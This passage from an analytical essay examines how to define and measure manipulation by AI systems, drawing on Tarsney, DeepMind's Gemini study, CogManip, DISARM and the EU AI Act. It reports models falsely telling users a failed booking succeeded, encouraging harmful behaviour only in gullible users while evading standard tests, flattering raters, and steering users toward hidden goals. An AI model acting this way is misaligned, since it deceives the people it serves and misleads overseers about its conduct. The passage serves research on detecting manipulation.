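These interpretations are also among the simplest by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, which is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Running any correct planner on its reward function reproduces the person's behaviour, so the program for a correct pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The programs for the three extreme pairs are barely longer than that. The first, for example, only adds a reward of 1 for the action she takes and 0 for any other, and a planner that picks the largest reward.

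A sensible description of a person needs much more detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers, though irrelevant, changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible planner would have to include the size of this effect for each kind of good and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Even if a rule excluded the absurd interpretations, every sensible pair (*p*, *R*) would still have a counterpart (−*p*, −*R*), a person who wants the opposite and plans against those wants. Both behave identically and take about the same amount of code to describe. An observer who relied on simplicity therefore could not distinguish a patient who wants to live from one who wants to die but consistently chooses what keeps them alive.

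The absurd pairs certainly exist, but their simplicity depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible description is short. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible descriptions are more complex, and they support this with informal arguments. They also consider measures of simplicity that penalise slow programs, and conclude that these don't solve the problem.

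Assuming that people plan perfectly would rule out the last two interpretations but would not reveal what they believe. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies AI systems that make the best choice according to an internal causal model. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works in ordinary patients. An observer wants to know which it would choose for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level.

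Two internal models fit everything the observer has seen. Under the first, treatment 0 would succeed in 20% of the new patients and treatment 1 in 80%. Under the second, treatment 0 would succeed in 80% and treatment 1 in 40%, so the observer cannot tell which treatment the system would prefer. In other cases behaviour rules out some choices, and Bellot and colleagues derive exact conditions for when this happens. The paper is about AI systems, but a patient whom we treated as a perfect planner would raise the same difficulty. To apply the gap formula, we need to know what her evidence supports, and her past choices may not show how she understands her situation.

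### What a few assumptions can add

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. They suggest that a few weak normative assumptions might be enough to infer the rest from data. A common assumption in AI research is noisy rationality, on which a person chooses each action with a probability that grows with its value:

P(*a*) ∝ exp(β*V*(*a*)).

A model of rational choice that allows for random slips lets a system infer what someone wants, but it handles systematic mistakes badly. If a patient accepts an operation every time she hears its survival rate, the system will infer that she values operations described in that way.

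A developer could add the assumption that patients don't care about wording for its own sake. Few people would object to this, and it rules out the first extreme interpretation, but it doesn't show whether the patient was mistaken when she accepted or when she refused. For that, the developer needs another assumption, perhaps that she chooses better after hearing both figures. Each assumption is modest, but together they form a partial theory of good reasoning, which the developer will have to extend as new cases arise.

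People often agree about who is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans must share assumptions of this kind. That agreement could help anyone who wants to write down a standard. But they also cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree about the rational answer to Allais's puzzle. Some of Slovic and Tversky's subjects changed their answer after hearing an argument for the other side.

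Observing a person's brain might reveal some of what their behaviour doesn't. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think he has the better hand. If her brain ran a program that estimated her chance of winning, calling when the chance was above one half would mean she wanted the money, and calling when it was below one half would mean she wanted to flatter Bob. But an observer would first have to know that a particular signal in her brain represented her chance of winning, and this interpretation needs assumptions too.

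A more ordinary solution is to ask people what they want. Most patients would presumably say that their decision shouldn't depend on whether they hear "90% survival" or "10% mortality". Strictly speaking, these answers are just more behaviour, and some odd planner would explain them too. To treat them as evidence, the developer has to assume that people generally have some idea of what they want and try to tell the truth about it. We all make that assumption every day, and it is much weaker than expected utility theory. But answers can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and the AI system may be the one asking them. Replacing the rational agent altogether with a person's considered answer is a separate proposal.

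In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to define what is better for a person without appealing to hidden wants. They propose to call one option better for her than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, under any conditions in which she might choose, including different wordings. This definition requires no planner, no reward function and no theory of why she chooses as she does.

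In the framing case, this criterion ranks neither accepting nor refusing as better for the patient, because she accepts after one wording and refuses after the other. That may be reasonable, given how little her behaviour shows. Bernheim and Rangel also allow an analyst to disregard choices made under suspect conditions, such as when people misunderstand their options. An analyst who disregarded the choices made after hearing only the survival rate would conclude that refusing is better, while one who disregarded the choices made after the other wording would conclude that accepting is better.

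Clearer cases require the same step. Suppose a patient refuses an operation under every condition except one, in which her adviser nags her for ten days. If her acceptance is treated like any other choice, refusing no longer counts as better for her, so the nagging has not led her to a worse option. The analyst must exclude the choice she made under pressure before concluding that it has, and needs some account of what was wrong with the pressure to justify that exclusion.

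## Can the person's own informed judgement serve as the standard?

An analyst who doesn't want to decide which of a patient's choices to disregard could ask the patient whether, after reading about the operation and thinking it over, she stands by the consent she gave on the tenth day of nagging. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) bases a definition of manipulation on this question. A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person's behaviour further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". These conditions are met when she has seen all the available information relevant to the choice and has had enough time to deliberate, given how hard the choice is. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs about some question further from those she would endorse under such conditions.

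### Why the standard is the person's own

The philosopher Tarsney wants stricter rules for AI systems than people apply to one another. We tolerate a teacher who overstates her confidence in a pupil, partly because we expect such remarks and discount them. An AI system could do much more harm with mild distortions because it can produce them in enormous numbers and tailor them to each reader.

He sets three requirements for a definition. It should cover misleading truths, such as a politician's remark that "some people" may pay higher taxes under his plan when he knows it will raise everyone's taxes. It should not depend on what the system believes or intends, because researchers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions, and a system that talks voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous either way. And it should compare a person's beliefs and choices with those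 she would endorse, rather than with those that are true, rational or good.

He defends the last requirement by arguing that objective standards permit paternalism. Suppose developers train a system to bring people's beliefs into line with the evidence. Because some people overreact to reports of rare side effects, the system might conceal evidence about a vaccine's side effects to keep them confident, as they rationally should be, that vaccines are generally safe. A system trained to promote people's good might exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise. By the objective standard, neither system would be misleading anyone. Distinguishing benevolent paternalism from abuse would require controversial judgements about rationality and value, and in practice the system would promote the views of its developers or regulators.

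Philosophers have often analysed what someone ought to do by imagining an ideal version of her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* points out that nobody can reach the states of mind these theories describe, which in one theory include omniscience. Tarsney's conditions are less demanding. The person sees only publicly available information, and she need not draw the right conclusions from it or even come to know anything. She may deliberate badly, and she has limited time and other resources. Experimenters could put real people in roughly this position and see what they say.

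The person in semi-ideal conditions judges what is appropriate in her actual circumstances, and this may differ from what she would do in the semi-ideal ones. For example, a patient who knows little about an operation may need a second opinion. If she had read everything available, she would not need one, but she could still judge that someone who hadn't should get one.

### How far is too far?

For a yes-or-no question, Tarsney compares probabilities. Suppose a patient thinks an operation is 40% likely to relieve her pain, but would endorse 70% under semi-ideal conditions. A statement misleads her if it moves her estimate further from 70%, as any statement that lowers it would.

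"Further" could refer to the plain difference between the two numbers. Tarsney also suggests Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. If *q* is the probability she would endorse and *p* the one she holds, one version of it is

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

| Her estimate | Plain difference from 0.7 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
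| 0.4 (before any statement) | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite |

By both measures, a statement that moves her to 0.3 is deceptive and one that moves her to 0.6 is not. A statement that makes her certain leaves the plain difference unchanged, but the divergence becomes infinite because she no longer allows for the 30% chance of failure. At 0.95 the measures disagree, because the plain difference has shrunk while the divergence has grown. To choose between them, an evaluator has to decide how bad overconfidence is, which is a small judgement about how people ought to hold beliefs.

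Choices have no obvious distance between them, so Tarsney uses a ranking. A statement is manipulative if it tends to get someone to choose an option that she would regard, under semi-ideal conditions, as worse for her actual circumstances than the option she would have chosen without the statement.

This definition does well on several cases that the other definitions couldn't handle. Patients who accept an operation when told its survival rate but refuse it when told its death rate are inconsistent, and their behaviour doesn't show which answer is the mistake. Each patient can say which it is after thinking over both figures. A baseline of natural change couldn't distinguish a tutor who teaches algebra from one who teaches falsehoods, but a pupil would presumably endorse only the first tutor's lessons. The definition also applies to Janice without anyone else having to decide how guilty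 she ought to feel. Her father manipulated her if she would still want her holiday after reading about Brazil and thinking about her parents' fears. In the case where she embezzled money, he didn't manipulate her if she would endorse returning it.

The definition also covers a lot of ordinary bad advice. An honest informer who shows someone an accurate record for one slot machine, and so leads her to choose a worse one, counts as manipulating her. Tarsney is willing to include behaviour that we wouldn't call manipulative in a human, because he is concerned with the effect on the listener.

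Judging only by effects gives the opposite result for the nurse who flirts with her heart patient. If he would endorse taking his medicine, she hasn't manipulated him. Tarsney's standard therefore still allows some paternalism. A system that exaggerated the benefits of exercise would count as deceptive, because people would not endorse the exaggerated belief. But a system that shamed them into exercising, without changing any belief, could count as neither deceptive nor manipulative if they would endorse the exercise.

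Restricting the evidence to public information creates another gap. A clinic's chatbot might have access to unpublished records of failed operations while all the public evidence is favourable. If it tells a patient that the operation is reliable, it moves her towards the belief she would endorse after reading the public record. A developer could close this gap by also including in the evidence any information the system can access.

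### Measuring what people would endorse

Tarsney describes a direct test that measures what people believe or choose without the AI system, what they believe or choose after exposure to it, and what they endorse under conditions as close to semi-ideal as evaluators can arrange. Evaluators would need to repeat the comparison for many people and many questions, perhaps using prompts that encourage the system to deceive.

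He thinks this is unrealistic at scale. A single model would take thousands of hours of human work, and developers can cheaply produce customised versions of it, any of which might mislead people even if the original did not.

Using the same people for all three measurements is also a problem, because what they read for one could affect the next. Evaluators could assign different people to each condition, but they would then be comparing group averages, which, like opinion surveys, could hide opposite changes in individuals.

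Tarsney's alternative is to train a "defensive system" that detects misleading statements and adds context to them. Developers could reward the system when its comments lead people to the conclusions that others reached after sustained inquiry, and would have to collect those conclusions only about once per generation of AI systems. But every choice about what those others read, and for how long, would then affect the system's later output. Tarsney says that legally requiring the use of such systems would be desirable only with very strong assurances that their training was politically neutral, for instance because the feedback came from a random sample of the population.

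### Who decides what is relevant?

Tarsney doesn't assume that people deliberate well, and so avoids much of what a normative model of reasoning would contain. But someone still has to set up the deliberation. The internet has more information about most operations than a patient could read, and much of it is wrong. An experimenter who selects material for her has to judge what is relevant to her decision. In Breakey's abortion example, Anna would leave out the facts about fetal development that Bob would want to see.

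The patient could search for herself, but she might never find the most important study. Or the experimenter could include whatever any sizeable group considers relevant. That seems an improvement, since it replaces a theory of relevance with something like a vote. But someone would still have to decide which groups are sizeable and how to fit their material into the time available.

How much time is adequate depends on how difficult the question is. An experimenter could avoid judging its difficulty by letting the patient continue until her answer stopped changing. But people also stop changing their minds because they are tired or have already announced a decision.

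The word "endorse" brings in a standard of reasoning more directly. Tarsney explains it as endorsing something "as rational or otherwise appropriate", so the person must have some idea of what is rational. The gap formula also needed such a standard, but the developer had to supply it, whereas here each person uses her own. What she would consider rational after a week's reading is a descriptive fact about her, and an evaluator can record her verdict without knowing how she reached it.

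A person's own informed judgement may be a poor standard. Suppose a woman would still think vaccines dangerous after reading everything available. A sound argument that persuades her they are safe moves her away from the belief she would endorse, perhaps because she would find the replies to it more convincing than they are. Under Tarsney's definition, the argument is deceptive. Reflection might also fail to protect the woman who feels far too guilty, since she may go on thinking she deserves to feel that way. An objective standard would avoid both results, but it would overrule each woman's own judgement.

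### When the order of evidence matters

The definition works best if informed reflection leads to a single answer. A perfect Bayesian would reach the same belief regardless of the order of her evidence, but real people may not. *Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, cites survey research in which the wording and order of questions systematically changed the answers. It concludes that asking people for their preferences helps form them.

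Suppose the patient who starts at 0.4 would end at 0.7 if she read about the operation's benefits first, but at 0.45 if she read about its risks first. An adviser's statement moves her to 0.6. If the standard is 0.7, the statement brings her closer to the belief she would endorse (0.1 away instead of 0.3). If the standard is 0.45, it takes her further from that belief (0.15 away instead of 0.05), so it is deceptive.

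An evaluator could average the results from the two orders, which gives 0.575 and clears the adviser of manipulation. But neither order sets the standard for her on its own, and there is no obvious reason why their average should.

It seems better to treat everything from 0.45 to 0.7 as acceptable and count a statement as deceptive only if it leaves her further outside that range. A statement that moved her to 0.3 or to certainty would still be deceptive, but one that moved her to 0.6 would not. This requires no theory about the right order, but it lets a persuader choose where in the range she ends up. If the patient would have the operation at 0.6 and refuse it at 0.5, the persuader could decide for her without breaking the rule. The range may also be widest for questions where people's values conflict, which is where a developer would most like protection.

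### Preferences about preferences

People also have views about their own preferences, and these could help determine which changes they would endorse. Ashton and Franklin proposed that recommenders learn such views. They separate liking something from liking that one likes it. Someone with a guilty pleasure, such as a film she enjoys but wishes she didn't, may still not want to stop enjoying it, so they treat wishes about one's future preferences separately. They also distinguish preferences about how one's preferences change. An introverted professor may be glad to make himself more outgoing to teach better, but object if someone else does it to him.

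Adding this last kind of preference to Tarsney's definition would let it account for objections to methods. An evaluator could ask the heart patient whether he endorses taking the medicine and whether he endorses the nurse's flirting as a way to get him to take it. If he approves only of the result, she has manipulated him. The evaluator still needs no theory of how he ought to reason. But people can object to honest methods too. If a user would resent any contradiction, a system that corrected his mistakes would count as manipulating him.

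*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) raises a problem for semi-ideal conditions. A person may not want her preferences to depend on having full information, freedom from pressure and enough time to think. She might feel that her true preferences emerge in her more emotional moments, and the paper cites evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. For example, a man who thinks he should follow his feelings about whom to marry may not accept the conclusion he would reach after a month of reading research on divorce.

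Tarsney could reply that the man, after his month of reading, might endorse following his feelings as appropriate. That is a good reply, but it still lets his reflective judgement overrule the one he makes in love. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak higher-order preference, meaning a preference about one's preferences, shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one, so somebody has to compare their strengths.

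### Which self should judge?

If an AI system changes what someone wants, that person may judge the change differently before and after it happens. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn to soothe her worries about her health, because this works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up content with an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the first request.

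The paper shows how much depends on which of a person's selves an AI system tries to satisfy. In its main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. As he is now, Bob would score the system −100 each time it showed him the theories and 10 each time it didn't. As a conspiracy theorist, he would score it 100 for showing them and −100 for not doing so. The totals over three rounds are as follows.

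| Who judges | System shows them every time | System never shows them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is in each round | 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |

Under two of the three standards, the system does best by converting Bob. Judging the system by Bob's final views gives it the most freedom, because it can ignore all of his earlier objections, and converting him is the better choice even if there is only one round.

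Bob's initial preferences give the answer most people would want here, but only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had started as a believer, a system following his initial preferences would keep him one and draw him back if he drifted away. A therapy chatbot that followed a client's initial preferences might encourage the unhealthy patterns of thought the client arrived with.

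The paper then gives a second example with exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can urge her to exercise. She doesn't want it to, but once she has exercised she is glad, and wants the trainer to urge her on even when she is tired. Many readers will side with the later Diana and the earlier Bob, but a rule based only on the numbers can't support both judgements. Others may think the trainer should leave Diana alone. The paper's most cautious standard also requires this, because it permits influence only if every self would accept it.

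Tarsney's definition introduces another standard, the person's own judgement after informed reflection, which may resolve both stories. Given the relevant evidence, Bob might reject the conspiracy theories and Diana might welcome the exercise. But the definition doesn't specify whether they reflect before or after the influence. If Bob is already a committed believer when he reads the evidence, he may dismiss most of it as part of the conspiracy.

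### Endorsement with other limits

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the person at the end of the process the judge, but adds other restrictions. If τ is the whole course of events and θ_T is her state of preference at the end, the proposal requires that

*D*(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where *D* measures her dissatisfaction with what happened and ε is the most that designers will tolerate. *D* is high if she would prefer some readily available revision of events. The converted Bob would be satisfied, so this condition alone would allow the system to convert him.

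A further condition, "epistemic integrity", would probably prevent it. This condition requires that the expected factual error in beliefs that influence a person's preferences not increase. The paper applies it only to errors of fact, not moral disagreements, and advises caution where evidence is limited. The condition works well in Bob's case, since turning him into a conspiracy theorist would presumably give him many false beliefs.

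Alice's case is harder. Her assistant could reassure her with accurate statements, such as that one burger does little harm. It might also satisfy the paper's "inner coherence" condition, which limits conflict between a person's short-term wants and longer-term commitments, because the conflict disappears once Alice stops caring about her health. In the end she endorses everything. The remaining safeguard is the proposal's cap on how far the system may shift her preferences, but a cap low enough to stop this assistant might also stop one that was helping her to enjoy vegetables.

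Kanwal and Tran leave such cases open. They don't specify the tolerances, the measures of distance or the baseline, and they describe these as normative as well as empirical choices. They also accept that when a person is already addicted, comparing her with how she would have developed without intervention is not enough, because protecting her agency may require changing that course.

### When manipulation produces the endorsement

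Alice's contentment illustrates a general objection to any standard based on endorsement. A cult recruiter might change a man's values so thoroughly that he would still endorse joining after a month with all the relevant information. If his present judgement is the standard, the recruiter hasn't manipulated him, but a less skilled recruiter whose converts came to regret joining would have manipulated them. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ordinary training of language models already has a similar weakness. Human raters compare responses after reading them, so a model can gain by flattering the raters or hiding information from them.

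One reply is to use the judgement he would have made before he met the recruiter. Evaluators of a new AI system could approximate this by giving the relevant information to similar people who had never used the system. This standard would identify the recruiter's influence as manipulation. It would also discount some welcome changes, because a pupil who has never enjoyed mathematics may not be able to tell, even after reading a great deal about it, whether she would be glad to enjoy it. And someone else may already have manipulated the earlier judgement.

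Alternatively, evaluators could tell the man exactly how he came to want what he wants, and see whether he still endorses it. This repeats the disclosure comparison, but uses his considered view instead of his first reaction. It fits Tarsney's definition, since the history of an influence is plainly relevant to whether one should trust its results. But conversations with an AI system are usually not public, so they don't count as available information. Tarsney suggests, for other reasons, that AI-generated content should identify the model, the prompt and the full original output, which would also make more of this history available to the person reflecting on it. These rules would probably expose many manipulators, though a man who knows all the cult's methods may still be grateful for them.

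People could also say in advance which methods of changing them they accept. Alice did something like this when she told her assistant to refuse future requests. Ashton and Franklin think that preferences about preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But they admit that a serious illness can change that wish, and that a recommender might learn to change it too. Using preferences about those preferences doesn't help, because a system could also influence them. Holding people permanently to their earlier wishes would avoid this problem, but it would also keep them from changing their minds for good reasons.

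A defender of Tarsney's approach might accept the verdict on the cult. If a man has seen all the evidence, including how the recruiter worked on him, and has had time to think, then anyone who still calls his choice manipulated is claiming to know better than he does how he should live. Tarsney wanted to keep that kind of claim out of AI systems. The position is consistent, but developers may find it hard to accept for a chatbot that has talked to a lonely teenager every day for a year. To forbid what the chatbot did even if the teenager endorses it, the developers would have to decide for themselves which methods or outcomes are bad.

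## What standard do current tests and laws apply?

Developers now test AI systems for manipulation, and European law bans some forms of it, so both developers and legislators have had to decide which methods of influence are bad. Their standards often appear in practical details, such as a grader's instructions or the choice of comparison group.

### Counting manipulative cues

For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers ran nine studies of the language model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. A grader can't see from a transcript whether a system has circumvented or depreciated someone's capacity to reason, which is how they define manipulation, so the researchers count eight cues instead:

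- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which means blaming or disparaging another group
- making the user doubt the people and institutions around her
- making her doubt her own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Some of the cues are defined using a normative model. An appeal to fear must provoke "excessive" negative emotions by exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones, so the grader has to know roughly how frightened the user ought to be. Maligning includes blaming someone without sufficient justification.

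Other cues take less judgement to apply but cover more innocent influence. An appeal to guilt is anything that makes a person feel she has acted wrongly, even if she has. Janice's father would be using this cue when he urged her to return the money she embezzled. A system that warned a user about an unreliable website would be using another cue, making her doubt her surroundings.

The grader, another language model, agreed with outside experts on about 95% of clear examples. The researchers also asked ordinary people to label harder cases, which an earlier version of the grader had flagged. The grader's accuracy on these cases was only 57%.

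Experts also labelled a small set of the hard cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.15 with the AI grader and −0.046 with the laypeople. The researchers take this as a sign that the grader applies a more stable concept of the cues than laypeople do. But 0.15 is very low, which suggests that the number of cues found in hard cases depends heavily on who labels them.

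### Did the cues change minds?

Each participant first gave an opinion on a public policy, or on a choice between two investment funds or two food supplements. About a third then talked to Gemini, which was told to use manipulative cues to pursue a hidden goal. Another third talked to Gemini when it had a hidden goal but no instruction to use the cues, and was told not to deceive or invent misinformation. The rest read cards that also favoured one side.

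The researchers graded only the policy conversations for cues. In those conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's responses contained a cue when it had instructions to use cues, and 8.8% did when it had no such instructions. The table shows how many participants changed sides, counting only those who began on the side that the AI or the cards opposed.

| Topic | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to use cues |
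|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the AI that used cues more than three times as often changed hardly any more minds, and the difference was not statistically significant. The difference in finance was not significant either. Health was the only topic where the instruction to use cues clearly increased the number of people who changed sides.

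Individual cues didn't consistently predict success either. Participants changed their minds less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it maligned others or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are correlations, and Gemini may, for instance, have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

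The researchers call their measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" because it includes changes caused by honest argument. They cite large experiments from 2025 by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the number of facts in an AI system's messages did more to persuade people than personalisation did. A big effect may therefore mean that people learned something, or that the system chose its facts as selectively as Anna did with Bob.

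The study uses changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harm, since harming participants on purpose would be unethical. The stakes were small. For example, participants could give up part of a $3 bonus to support a fictitious campaign group. The study counted moving imaginary savings from a risky fund to a steady one the same as moving them the other way. This measure doesn't require a theory of good reasoning or of people's interests, but without one it can't show that anyone was worse off.

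The comparison group affects the results too. The cards in the health studies, presented as focus group reviews, were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the AI did so poorly there. Responses in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

In the paper's own account of manipulation, rational persuasion has transparent goals, but counting cues does not test for this. Gemini's goal was hidden in both AI groups. Participants who discussed policy with the AI that was given only a goal rated it 3.7 out of 5 on average for being balanced and objective, although it was instructed to argue for one side. On a hidden-influence account, all of those conversations are suspect, even though nine in ten responses contained no cue.

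### A grader that must not give zero lightly

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human participants with a language model. Its 1,000 scenarios include dilemmas about purchases and careers. In each, the tested model receives a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, then has a four-turn conversation with GPT-4o, which plays the user. A second copy of GPT-4o scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, including fabrication, flattery, false urgency and emotional blackmail.

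Thirteen models went through all the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150, well above the other nine. GPT-5.4 was in the lower group despite being one of the most capable models tested. Two of the strategies, flatly denying facts and refusing to give up a refuted claim, never appeared in 13,000 conversations.

The grader's instructions set much of the standard. Under them, one extra sentence of empathy or an apparently neutral suggestion can be manipulation, and the grader must not give a zero lightly. If the tested model plans a strategy in its private reasoning and then carries it out, the grader must award points. This comes close to counting all intentional influence as manipulation. A system that decided to comfort a grieving user, and did so, might well score a point or two for excessive empathy.

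Yue and colleagues also told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and complete and to respect the user's autonomy. Its average scores fell by 1.41 points for fostering dependence and 1.03 points for emotional blackmail, but its scores rose for vagueness, deception about its aims and pretending to be neutral. A grader looking for false neutrality will have trouble recognising real neutrality, and the researchers suggest that the increases may reflect cautious wording rather than harm.

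To measure effects, the same grader gives the simulated user a "resistance" score between 0 and 1. It takes the user's position at the start as the baseline and judges how far the user's way of understanding the problem, seeing risks or making decisions has shifted by the end. The grader is supposed to look for resistance to covert manipulation, but it has no rule for excluding shifts caused by good arguments, so a pupil whose tutor cleared up a misconception could get a low score.

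Across 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, higher manipulation scores went with lower resistance scores, with a correlation of −0.89. This is weaker evidence than it appears against DeepMind's finding that manipulative cues don't reliably predict effects, for two reasons. The grader produces both scores in a single answer, so rating a conversation as manipulative may by itself lower the resistance score. The researchers also wrote susceptibility into the simulated user's instructions, which have her waver with a probability of 30–60% whenever the AI targets one of her weaknesses.

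Fourteen people also scored 1,680 of the conversations. Some gave totals ranging from 0 to 120, while most of the AI grader's totals were between 20 and 40. The researchers rescaled every annotator's scores to have the same average and spread, and found a correlation of 0.459 between the human and AI scores, which they regard as support for the grader's reliability.

A correlation of that size means the two sets of scores share about a fifth of their variation. The rescaling also removes any disagreement about how much manipulation there was overall. A developer could perhaps use such scores to rank models, but not to decide how much manipulation is too much.

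### Telling users about the hidden goal

A third test uses a definition with no standard of reasoning. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as an AI system covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that person. In the study, 488 people sought advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that exposed the model's tactics and aims during the conversation, and their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people without it.

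This is nearly the disclosure comparison from the discussion of hidden influence, carried out on real people. The interface revealed the model's objective, but it also labelled particular messages as manipulative and explained what harm they might do. Some of the 78% may therefore come from the warnings themselves persuading people. If the interface had revealed only the objective, the result would show that most of the model's influence depended on concealment.

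Every participant talked to a model with a harmful objective, so we also can't tell whether the same warnings would have put people off good advice. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that badly judged warnings may make users too sceptical.

The definition needs no theory of rationality, but the interface needs some standard for choosing which messages to label. The first version used a list of 17 tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority. Citing a medical authority is often a sensible way to support a claim, so somebody has to decide when it deserves a warning. The definition would also cover a fitness app that secretly aimed to get its users to exercise. Like other accounts of hidden influence, it would leave out open nagging.

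### When a system learns from its users' approval

These tests examine finished models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment on how training might produce manipulation. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to get the equivalent of a thumbs-up from simulated users. The model behaved well in nearly all conversations at first, but began to behave badly within a few rounds of training.

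In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to tell her that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told the model about a temptation such as drug use or theft, and it learned to encourage those who would reward encouragement. Some larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behavior.

In the conversations about temptation, the researchers made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning these users would approve of responses they shouldn't. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from the original model's.

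Averages, including DeepMind's percentages, can therefore hide serious manipulation of a few people. An evaluator has to decide whose reasoning the test should protect. Williams and colleagues created their gameable users by asking a language model for people who were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. They chose temptations that almost anyone would consider harmful, but most real cases would be harder to classify.

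The researchers tried to prevent the problem by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. An auditor needs only a standard of truth to detect the lies, but to object to the question about the weather, she has to know why the model asked it or whether the weather was a good reason to stay at home.

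The model's private reasoning may not help a grader recognize manipulation. When the researchers let a trained model reason before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though it often also showed a willingness to deceive users for their own good. A grader who relied on this reasoning, as CogManip's does in part, could mistake manipulation for kindness. So could anyone who applied Noggle's influencer-relative standard and accepted the model's stated ideals at face value.

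The experiment used simulated users and models that are now old. A much newer model used some manipulative cues when DeepMind gave it only a goal to pursue (the 8.8% result), but that result doesn't show whether the model learned to do so from people's approval.

### The European prohibition

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, prohibits certain manipulative systems in Article 5(1)(a). Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, examine the version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. Under that version, a system is illegal if it meets all of these conditions:

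1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
3. It does this by appreciably impairing their "ability to make an informed decision".
4. It thereby causes someone to take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
5. The decision causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to somebody.

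The fourth condition is a baseline, and the fifth is a judgement about harm. The third relies on a model of the person, because it assumes that people can normally make informed decisions and that an influence can noticeably reduce this ability. A court would compare a person's ability to decide with what it would have been without the influence, so it wouldn't need to imagine a perfect Bayesian, but it would still need to know what the ability consists of.

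If the ability consists of having accurate information and understanding it, the false survival rate from the earlier test cases would impair it, while the true infection rate would improve it, even for a patient who changed hospitals and came to harm. The third condition therefore protects honest advice that meets the fourth and fifth. But a patient who gives in after ten days of nagging may be well informed. To cover her case, a court would have to count freedom from pressure as part of the ability and decide how much pressure is too much.

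Franklin and colleagues propose a definition to fill this gap. Under their definition, a person makes an informed decision only if they fully understand the relevant information, outcomes and alternatives; have accurate and sufficient information; are not subjected to subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques; and understand how much the AI system is influencing their choice.

Full comprehension is a demanding standard. Few patients fully understand an operation before they agree to it. Under this standard, a company could argue that its system had not impaired an ability its users never had. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether the system made users' understanding worse.

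Requiring that an informed decision be free of manipulative techniques is circular unless those techniques are defined separately, because the law would prohibit manipulation that impairs informed decisions. Franklin and colleagues avoid the circle by defining manipulative techniques using the incentives, intent and covertness described by Carroll and colleagues, but they admit that covertness doesn't fit guilt trips.

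The other two requirements are easier to apply. On their account, information is sufficient if nobody has withheld anything crucial that could significantly influence the decision. An investigator could test this by seeing what people choose when they have the missing fact, without having to decide how much weight that fact deserves. She could also ask users whether they knew the system was trying to influence them.

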